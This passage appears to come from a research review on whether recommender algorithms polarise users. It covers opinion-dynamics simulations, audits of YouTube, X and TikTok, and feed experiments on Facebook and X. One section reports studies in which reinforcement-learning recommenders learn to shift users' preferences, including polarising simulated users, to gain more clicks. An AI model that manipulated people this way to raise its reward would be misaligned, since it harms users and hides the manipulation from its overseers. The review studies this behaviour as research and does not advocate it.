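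The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how much the user likes the item. The user's taste turns towards the item if the product is positive and away from it if negative.

Suppose η is 0.1 and an item is 60 degrees from the user's taste, so their inner product is 0.5. If the platform shows only this item, the inner product reaches 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after 20. In this model, a platform can therefore get high ratings easily by repeating any item the user mildly likes. A platform that judged its success by ratings would be unable to tell whether it had learned the user's taste or changed it.

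If the system instead keeps recommending each user the closest available item, users who share a closest item end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarisation, because the population may end up in many small clusters spread in all directions.

Dean and Morgenstern propose recommending a random mix of items, weighted so that their pulls on the user's taste cancel out. If one item lies 30 degrees to the left of the user's taste and another 30 degrees to the right, each should be shown half the time. If they are 20 and 40 degrees away, the closer one should be shown about 61 percent of the time. This method requires suitable items on different sides of the user's taste, users who become less impressionable over time, and an estimate of what the user liked before the platform started influencing them. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions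 under which a platform could infer those initial preferences from the user's reactions.

A different kind of randomness has the opposite effect under the same rule. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues that the population splits into two opposite camps if everyone sees the same items, chosen uniformly at random. People who slightly like an item move towards it, people who slightly dislike it move away, and each later item widens the gap.

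The most important difference between the models is the effect of a more mixed feed. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a mixed feed pulls people back to the middle because they move towards everything they see, whereas in this model it can drive them apart because they move away from what they dislike. Whether more variety would reduce clustering on a real platform depends on which rule describes people better, and simulations can't determine that.

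### Starting conditions and viral posts

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users of a TikTok-like feed for 1,000 rounds. A user's opinion moves towards a video in proportion to how much of it they watch, but they keep some attachment to their initial opinion. The recommender chooses videos based on the user's past likes, their viewing time and what is popular with all users.

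When most users started near the middle, less exploration led to more polarisation. At the settings with the least exploration, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about a third. But a population that started out divided became somewhat less polarised at every setting. Whether recommenders polarise users in a model can therefore depend on how opinions are distributed at the start.

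Showing users the same content reduced polarisation. In one run, a nearly neutral video went viral after about 800 rounds, the recommender showed it to everyone, and opinions converged around it. For the same reason, giving popularity more weight in the ranking can reduce polarisation in this model. But a neutral video can become this popular only if moderates like videos as readily as everyone else. In the popularity-ranking model of Germano and colleagues, extreme users react more, so ranking by popularity promotes partisan items instead.

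Engineers could also write their aims for users' opinions into the recommender and have it calculate the sequence of posts that best meets them. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) finds that when a positivity condition on this optimisation problem fails, a recommender that is optimal by its own formula may still leave opinions unstable, or no optimal recommendation may exist.

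### Do systems change users to make them predictable?

In all of these models, users' tastes change as a side effect of the recommendations. Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that systems get more clicks by changing users' tastes to make them more predictable.

Suppose a user clicks on neutral posts with probability 0.5. The first partisan post has a 0.4 chance of a click, but seeing it shifts the user's tastes, so later partisan posts have a 0.6 chance. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the next post will show a neutral one, but a system that maximises expected clicks over ten posts will start with a partisan one, because ten partisan posts get 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8 clicks on average and ten neutral posts get 5.0.

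A recommender system can learn to increase clicks by changing users' tastes only if it plans over many steps, tastes respond to content, and its data are rich enough to reveal that response. It does not need a concept of preferences or politics. A test post that only reveals a user's existing politics can also lead to more clicks later, so training on clicks does not teach the system to distinguish learning about users from changing them.

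In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) analyse systems that meet the planning condition. These systems use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise total reward over time. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects a user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks, and those clicks are the reward. A system can therefore raise its reward by changing opinions, even though it never observes them. Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a feed of political content run by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The system consistently learned to polarise the simulated users early on and then show them content that matched their polarised opinions.

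*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders in another simulation. A system trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences to a single spot, and so did one that considered only the next choice, though less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The result shows that predictable users needn't be extreme or divided, since in this simulation they became more alike.

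Carroll and colleagues suggest checking a recommender before launch. Engineers would train a model of how users' preferences change, use it to predict the new system's effect, and penalise the system if the predicted changes differ from those they consider safe, such as the changes that random recommendations would produce.

Both simulations assume that content changes users' tastes, so they show what a planning system would do with that influence but not whether real systems have it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the amount of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

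Researchers also disagree about how common planning systems are. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved real-world performance. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods are largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. The disagreement may be partly about the extent of use, since a company can use reinforcement learning for only one component or only to plan within a single session. X's published formula includes no such planning.

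A simpler explanation for partisan feeds is that recommender systems show people what they already click on. In the forum discussion of Russell's claim, zdgroff doubted that today's algorithms could gain much more by changing people. Another participant proposed a test in which the system chooses between a post that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to, but polarises the people who do click. Only a system that gains from changing users should choose the polarising post. No platform seems to have published such a test.

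A platform's users can also become easier to predict because the less predictable ones leave. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. In each round, 40 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second get a recommendation, and everyone else quits. New users join each group in proportion to its current size. The first group's share falls from 49.5 to about 47 percent in one round and keeps shrinking, although nobody's tastes change.

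### Creators who follow their audience

In the models so far, the supply of posts is fixed, but people who post for a living respond to what gets rewarded. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds creators who move towards their audience's opinions, and users who influence their friends.

A small invented example shows how this feedback can form clusters. Four users have opinions of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and two creators are at −0.1 and 0.3. The recommender matches each user with the nearest creator, so one creator gets the two negative users and the other gets the two positive users. The creators move to the average of their audiences, −0.4 and 0.4, and the users then move halfway towards their creator, to −0.5, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The gap between the two middle users has grown from 0.4 to 0.6, while the gap within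 each pair has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2. The users now form two clusters, although the most extreme users have become more moderate.

Schüepp and colleagues show that a recommender that only maximises users' satisfaction makes creators cluster in this way. Their alternative also takes account of people within a chosen number of steps of the user in the social network. Including more distant connections produces fewer clusters but leaves users less satisfied. They also cite a 2024 model by Lin and colleagues in which standard ways of adding diversity did not prevent polarisation once creators could adapt. A recommender can't keep showing a wide range of views if creators stop producing some of them.

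### Moderates who fall silent

Opinion can also look more divided than it is. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, Sarkar and Hadfield (2024) keep opinions fixed and model only the decision to speak. Users find speaking more rewarding when their own side uses strong language and less rewarding when the other side does. People with extreme opinions tend to speak forcefully, and as the tone gets harsher, moderates find it better to stay silent.

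Suppose 100 people hold opinions from −2 to 2, with 10 at each end, 20 at −1, 20 at 1 and 40 at 0. If 80 percent of those at the ends post, along with 30 percent of those at −1 and 1 and 10 percent of those at 0, then 32 people post. Half of them are at the ends, compared with a fifth of the population.

In the model, partisan organisations make this worse by persuading each side that the other is more extreme than it is. A recommender that maximises engagement then sorts users into communities around different kinds of organisation. In the partisan communities, the silent members tend to be moderates who believe that others are extreme. Showing people a random selection of posts wouldn't correct that impression, because these moderates don't post. Sarkar and Hadfield suggest reducing exposure to the partisan organisations' messages instead.

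According to *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025), moderation can silence people even when its rules treat both sides alike. When a platform removes toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more readers. If 70 percent of users belong to one side and each civil post gains 20 readers, a creator from the majority gains 14 allies and 6 opponents, while a creator from the minority gains 6 allies and 14 opponents. If people are hostile enough to the other side, this extra attention may lead the minority creator to post less.

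In this model, personalisation protects minority creators by keeping their posts away from hostile readers, so a more mixed feed can reduce the range of views people are willing to post. However, personalisation also limits those creators' reach and can bring back toxic posts within each side.

### What the models assume and cannot show

Most of these models reduce a user's political views to a position on a line, or an arrow, and update it with a fixed formula. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) criticises earlier work for leaving out how people influence each other through language, and uses language models as simulated users. This makes the conversations more realistic, but a language model's reaction to an argument isn't evidence of how a person would react.

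The models also tend to assume that people engage with posts they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with posts because they find them offensive or enraging. An aggregator that learned from such clicks would show people more of what they oppose, and the models' formulas would give quite different results. Hardly any of the models include dislike of the other side, so we can learn little from them about affective polarisation.

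A rising click rate on a running platform could mean that the recommender system has learned about its users, that the users have changed, or that the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these possibilities are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning.

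A platform could separate some of these explanations by giving a random group of users an evenly mixed feed after months of personalisation. If the user in the first example still clicked on 60 percent of sport posts and 50 percent of political ones, only the feed had narrowed. If the user's click rate on political posts had fallen to 30 percent, and hadn't fallen among similar users whose feeds had been mixed all along, the narrow feed had probably changed the user's tastes.

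## What audits find about clusters on real platforms

An audit tests a platform from outside, using automated accounts or data donated by users. It can show whether real feeds separate into clusters as simulated ones do, but not whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Telling supply from demand

The main difficulty is separating what a platform supplies from what its users want. Suppose three quarters of the political videos somebody watches are right-wing. It could be that three quarters of the recommendations were right-wing and the user clicked without regard to politics. But the viewing history would look the same if 60 percent of the recommendations were right-wing and the user was twice as likely to click on those as on the others, since 0.6 × 2 / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75.

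The cheapest way to audit a platform is to run automated accounts that follow fixed rules, such as watching 100 left-wing videos and then always playing the next recommendation. Because researchers control every click, differences between the accounts' recommendations come from either chance or how the platform responds to their histories. But this method can't show what a real person would have clicked on, and the accounts' histories may be more one-sided than any real user's.

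Researchers can give automated accounts realistic histories by having several of them replay the same real person's viewing. One account then continues with that person's actual choices while the others follow recommendations. The difference between what the accounts watch shows how far the person's choices depart from what the platform would have recommended.

A more expensive design is to recruit real users, who install a browser extension that records the recommendations in their own accounts. Researchers can let some participants choose freely and tell others what to click, then compare the two groups to see how much users' choices contribute to the recommendations.

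### Clusters and tilts

Audits look for several patterns that people often treat as one. Feeds may cluster, with left-wing users seeing mostly left-wing content and right-wing users mostly right-wing content. A platform may tilt everyone's feed towards the same party. It may also show people extreme content from the opposing side, which looks like healthy variety if researchers count only how many sources come from each side.

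Clustering and tilt are easy to separate if each feed has a score, such as the percentage of right-wing items minus the percentage of left-wing items:

clustering = (score of right-wing accounts − score of left-wing accounts) / 2

tilt = (score of right-wing accounts + score of left-wing accounts) / 2

If right-wing accounts score 60 and left-wing accounts score −40, clustering is 50 and the tilt is 10 points to the right. Tilt is harder to measure reliably than clustering. If researchers draw the line between left and right slightly differently, all the scores move in the same direction, which changes the tilt much more than the clustering.

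### YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and had it play 20 recommended videos in a row. They estimated each video's slant from the well-known partisans followed by Twitter users who had shared it. The data are probably from 2022 or earlier, since the journal received the paper in August 2022.

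The first video on the homepage was very left-wing for 58.0 percent of very-left accounts and very right-wing for 65.5 percent of very-right accounts. The scores below apply the formulas above to the published percentages and also count milder videos on each side.

| Homepage videos counted | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts | Clustering | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First video | −61 | 73 | 67 | 6 to the right |
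| First eight videos | −34 | 54 | 44 | 10 to the right |

Clustering was much larger than the rightward tilt, but the tilt also appeared in other accounts. For accounts trained on centrist videos, 44 percent of first recommendations were right-wing or very right-wing and 30 percent were centrist. About thirty accounts that had watched equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing video also got mostly right-wing recommendations.

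There was little sign that recommendations grew steadily more extreme. For very-right accounts, the share of very right-wing recommendations after one video was 70 percent higher than at the start, but after 20 videos it was only 37 percent higher. For very-left accounts, there was no lasting rise. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average slant of like-minded videos moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. However, this average included only videos already in the most extreme category, which starts at 0.6, so it had limited room to move.

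Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. These rose from 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, and 36 percent of accounts encountered at least one. The list includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones, so these figures overstate exposure to extremism.

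*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It used viewing histories recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 from an American panel of desktop users. In early 2023, four automated accounts replayed the first 60 videos of each of 125 histories, 93 of them from a group whose news viewing was mostly far-right. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random sidebar video and one picked a random homepage video.

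On average, accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. On a score where zero is neutral, the estimated gap for somebody whose first 60 videos included no centrist, right-wing or far-right ones was 0.029 points when accounts followed the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos. For the top sidebar video, each far-right video in the history widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 of them would bring it to about 0.12, and each centrist video narrowed it by about 0.001. The recommendations therefore moderated the viewing of people who watched a lot of far-right content and made little difference to centrists. The gap didn't change as accounts watched more recommended videos.

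The researchers also switched accounts from watching far-right videos to watching moderate ones. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

These two audits disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with each other, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what the same person watched. The same recommendation can be like-minded by the first standard and moderating by the second. For example, the top recommendation for Haroon's very-right accounts was a very right-wing video 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 percent for centrist accounts. But the very-right accounts' viewing histories consisted entirely of such videos, so their top recommendations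 were more moderate than what they had watched.

The viewing histories also differed. Haroon's accounts watched only political videos from their assigned category or mix, whereas the far-right group made up only 1.12 percent of the real histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled. Haroon's accounts were also logged out, and the two teams scored partisanship differently, one by video and the other by channel.

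"Moderating" here means only that current recommendations are milder than a user's current choices. Some of those choices were clicks on recommendations, and years of recommendations may have helped form the user's tastes. The study's findings also don't cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. In autumn 2020, they had 1,639 Americans start from one of 24 videos while logged into their own accounts. Some clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking on the second one.

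Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose videos freely, but this difference disappeared when they followed a rule. The mild echo chamber therefore came mainly from users' choices. YouTube's next recommendations depended strongly on the video playing at the time, and only the last two videos had much influence. Recommendations covered a narrower political range as the session went on, and they moved both Democrats and Republicans towards moderately conservative videos rather than towards opposite extremes.

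An average can hide a few people whose experience is very different. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an earlier version of this study, in which all 527 participants followed rules instead of choosing freely. Fourteen of them, about 3 percent, ended up with recommendations that were both unusually narrow and more extreme than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study. Even so, that version found only a very small difference between liberals and conservatives, and a rightward tilt much larger than the echo chamber effect.

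Brown's result is compatible with strong clustering on the homepage, because the participants mostly moved from one video to the next, while the homepage relies more on an account's longer history. The participants also had varied histories, and the researchers tested them in a single session.

The direction of YouTube's tilt is less certain. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team's 2023 study of YouTube found a left-leaning skew. Different definitions of "centrist" could explain some of this conflict. They can't easily explain Brown's result, because that was a shift within a session, measured on one scale throughout. But even a real shift to the right could reflect a larger supply of conservative videos.

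### Extreme videos from both sides

*Social Identity Theory and Algorithmic Bias* (Carrasco-Farré, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2025) mapped 1.7 million recommendation links between more than 300,000 YouTube videos. The researchers compared this map with randomised versions to see which political categories linked to each other more often than expected by chance. For example, if 10 percent of links in the randomised maps led from centre-right videos to extreme right-wing ones, and 15 percent did in the real map, that would count as a bias towards extremes.

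They found such a bias within one side, from centre-right videos towards the extreme right. They also found links from each side's extreme to the other's, which they call "outgroup acrophily". According to Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think*, the links within a side were associated with anger and uncertainty, and those to the other side with disgust and sadness. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) gave automated accounts emotional preferences and found that recommendations reinforced the negative ones.

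A map of recommendation links doesn't show how many viewers followed them. Carrasco-Farré and colleagues argue that the platform's design amplifies the bias rather than merely reflecting users' preferences, but the links alone can't establish this. YouTube bases recommendations partly on what similar users watched, so a link from a left-wing video to a far-right one may exist because many left-wing viewers watched both, perhaps to see what the other side was saying.

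### Twitter and X

Audits of Twitter and X can compare the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same account.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, audited Twitter's recommender from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the American midterm elections. They analysed 18 automated accounts, each of which had started by following one Senate candidate and then gradually followed more people. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so Twitter had little information about them besides whom they followed.

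On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the algorithm moved the average author in the feed 0.12 points to the right. Following mostly right-leaning rather than mostly left-leaning accounts made a difference of 1.54 points, about 13 times as large. Clusters on Twitter therefore came mostly from follow lists, and the algorithm added a small shift to the right. Twitter also influenced those lists, since half of the accounts had built theirs from its suggestions.

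Accounts with right-leaning follow lists encountered at least one false or unsupported election rumour in 28 percent of sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14 percent on the chronological feed. The study detected no such increase for the other accounts.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to make automated accounts behave in a more lifelike way. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after Donald Trump's election victory. GPT-4o played 14 invented people with different politics and backgrounds, and decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The first two columns of figures give each type's share of all posts in the feed, and the last two give the relative change from the chronological to the algorithmic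 feed.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9 percent | 18.4 percent | +22.3 percent | +24.5 percent |
| Left-leaning | 6.5 percent | 6.1 percent | −1.4 percent | −17.0 percent |
| Polarising | 14.0 percent | 18.5 percent | +36.9 percent | +25.8 percent |
| Toxic | 3.9 percent | 5.4 percent | +80.3 percent | −4.0 percent |

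Right-leaning posts gained about equally in the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which shifted both towards the right. Only the right-leaning accounts' feeds became more one-sided, because they also showed fewer left-leaning posts. Toxic posts rose proportionally by a large amount in left-leaning accounts' feeds, but those posts could have come from either side, so the rise isn't clear evidence of exposure to the other side's extremes.

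The researchers also varied the age, gender and location that X could see or infer, while keeping each invented person's behaviour the same. This had no consistent average effect. Of 252 estimates, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so the effect may differ between kinds of user.

X may have learned these accounts' preferences faster than it learns most people's, because the researchers told the model to react to at least one post in five. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Right-leaning posts may also have been unusually popular in the weeks after Trump's victory.

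The AI agents had fixed personalities, so the audit can't show what such a feed does to people's opinions. Measuring that requires an experiment on real users, such as the randomised one that found X's algorithm made users' opinions more conservative.

### TikTok

TikTok users have less control over their main feed, because it depends much less on whom they follow. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) audited this feed with automated accounts from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each new account spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the initial political videos to provide a neutral comparison. The team completed 323 of the 567 runs it attempted.

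Both Democratic and Republican accounts saw more content favouring their own side than neutral accounts did, so the feeds clustered. But Republican accounts saw about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content favouring the opposing side. By the formulas above, this is clustering combined with a rightward tilt, not a shift of every account towards one party, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

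Most of the gap in opposing content came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 percent of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 percent of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9 percent for Democratic accounts and 2.3 percent for Republican ones. The researchers classified whether videos supported or opposed a party, not how extreme they were, so this isn't the same pattern that Carrasco-Farré and colleagues describe on YouTube.

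The feeds became more partisan as the election approached, but this doesn't show that TikTok made individual users' feeds more partisan over time, because the researchers used new accounts every week. Within a single week, political recommendations jumped after the first day and then declined, though they stayed well above the neutral accounts' level. This is the opposite of some simulations, in which recommendations keep narrowing. However, the accounts watched everything TikTok showed them, including non-political videos, which would have signalled other interests to the system. A person who skipped those videos might have seen a different pattern.

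Likes, comments and follower counts didn't explain the skew in any of the 48 statistical models the researchers tried. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels they used for training belonged to office holders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. That difference could explain part of the skew if TikTok groups independent creators with more popular or more partisan channels. The researchers could classify only the 23 percent of videos that had English transcripts. They say they can't tell from their data whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the skew.

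### Which platforms show which pattern

| Platform and date of data | Like-minded clusters | Tilt | Extreme content from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2020 to 2023 | Strong on the homepages of accounts with one-sided histories; mild and mainly user-driven among real users | To the right in the audits by Haroon and Brown, to the left in another | In links between videos, according to Carrasco-Farré and colleagues |
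| Twitter, 2022 | Mainly from follow lists | Small, to the right | Not measured |
| X, 2024 | The algorithm made right-leaning accounts' feeds more one-sided | To the right | Unclear, because toxic posts could come from either side |
| TikTok, 2024 | On both sides, stronger for Republicans | To the right | Many attacks on Democrats, of unknown extremity |

The differences between rows may be due to dates and methods as much as platforms. The audits of Twitter, X and TikTok all took place around American elections, when feeds contain more politics than usual. Milli and colleagues found that in early 2023 Twitter's algorithm showed people more posts from the opposing side, but in the 2024 audit right-leaning accounts saw fewer such posts.

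### What audits can say about exploration

An audit records which posts appeared but not why the system chose them, so auditors can't easily tell whether a post was shown to test the user's tastes, because it was popular, or because the system guessed wrong. Vombatkere's estimate of how much TikTok explores has the same problem.

Accounts the platform knows little about are the most useful for this question, because a system that explores can learn the most from them. Twitter's algorithm generally didn't show Duskin's silent accounts more about the election. Election posts fell from 31 to 25 percent of the feed for left-leaning accounts, with no detectable change for the others. Posts by politicians rose from 2.9 to 5.4 percent. On TikTok, neutral accounts saw much less politics than accounts that had already watched political videos. Neither result looks like a platform using political posts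 to sort unfamiliar users, although some Twitter accounts' politics could already be inferred from their follow lists.

Identical accounts could provide a better test of whether a system explores. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that two accounts with the same history still get different recommendations, and Morosini and colleagues ran 20 copies of each invented person under each condition. If the system explores at random, the copies' recommendations should differ most when the accounts are new and become more alike as the system learns. But they can also differ because of timing or because the company is testing two versions of its software. The test would also miss exploration that isn't random, such as an upper confidence bound rule, which would show the same uncertain post to every copy.

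## What experiments find about feeds and political attitudes

To find out whether a feed changes people's political attitudes, researchers have to alter the feeds of randomly chosen people, then compare their survey answers with those of people whose feeds stayed the same. In the best-known experiments of this kind, academics worked with Meta around the 2020 American election to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw.

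### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts by moderate friends and by sources with politically mixed audiences. Their positions on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

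This result is hard to interpret because a chronological feed changes several things at once. Seeing less incivility might have improved people's feelings about the other side, while seeing more politics might have worsened those feelings.

Nyhan and colleagues ran a narrower experiment, in which they ranked like-minded sources lower and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. But more than half of the freed space went to sources that leaned neither way, which rose from 25.6 to 35.9 percent of the feed, while sources from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. Participants also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views, about one fewer a day, so the experiment hardly tested whether hostile posts make people more hostile.

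Another of the Meta studies had people leave the platform for six weeks and did not test ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that affective polarisation fell slightly and that votes shifted by 2.6 percentage points. The shift in votes was not statistically significant after the original researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

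### The dispute over emergency measures

For much of their experiment, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a modified version of Facebook's normal ranking algorithm. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the News Feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of these changes. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until March 2021.

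Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had about 59. Without a 24 percent reduction, it would have had about 78 (59 / 0.76). By this rough calculation, the normal algorithm still showed 22 percent less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, rather than 41 percent less.

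The true correction could be larger or smaller. The measures were in place for only a little over half of the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The 24 percent figure also comes from comparing the periods before and after the election, so it may partly reflect other changes in the news.

The original researchers replied that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and that their overall conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

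The dispute is mainly about exposure to misinformation, but it also affects the results on attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes in November and December 2020, while the emergency measures were in force. Both groups probably had tamer feeds than usual, which would make any harm from like-minded sources harder to detect. This weakens the evidence that Facebook's normal feed is harmless, but doesn't show that it is harmful.

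### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta studies had already been using an algorithmic feed, so researchers could only measure the effect of removing or weakening it. On X in 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues test, without the company's help, the effect of turning an algorithm on (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

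The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The table shows the changes in percentage points. The first column compares people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compares people who switched it off with people who kept it on.

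| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

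All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. For the three opinion questions, the estimates in the second column are precise enough to rule out that switching it off had an equal and opposite effect.

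Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people come to follow. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations, which made up 11 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27 percent in the chronological one. Some people who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they later returned to a chronological feed.

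To test this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never used it during the study. Switching it off had no such effect. However, only 599 participants provided this feed data in the final survey, and nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study, which would have been the most direct test.

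The asymmetry could also come from differences between the users who started on each feed. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

Neither switch measurably changed affective polarisation or party allegiance. The rightward shift in opinions isn't necessarily ideological polarisation, because if everyone moves half a point to the right on a scale from 0 to 10, they stay equally far apart.

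However, the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. For example, if Democrats stayed at 3 on average and everyone else moved from 6 to 6.2, the gap would grow from 3 to 3.2. An algorithm that favours one side would then have slightly increased ideological polarisation. The sample was too small to test this difference between the groups reliably.

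### More extreme recommendations on a YouTube-like site

The algorithm on X also changed other aspects of people's feeds, such as the amount of entertainment. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only the political slant of recommendations, using a copy of YouTube they had built. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total.

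*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version with three experiments and 7,851 people, describes the method. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, they watched a video on that subject, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some people, most of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others, half supported that side and half opposed it. All the videos came from YouTube, but the slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's own.

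The slanted recommendations made people's video consumption more segregated and changed how long they stayed on the site. They had no substantial effect on people's opinions about the policy or their feelings about the other party.

This is good evidence that a single session of one-sided recommendations doesn't radicalise large numbers of people, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out effects on small groups of especially susceptible people.

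A short calculation shows why small groups are such a problem. If researchers divide participants equally between two feeds, the smallest average effect they have an 80 percent chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about:

smallest detectable effect = 5.6 / √(number of participants)

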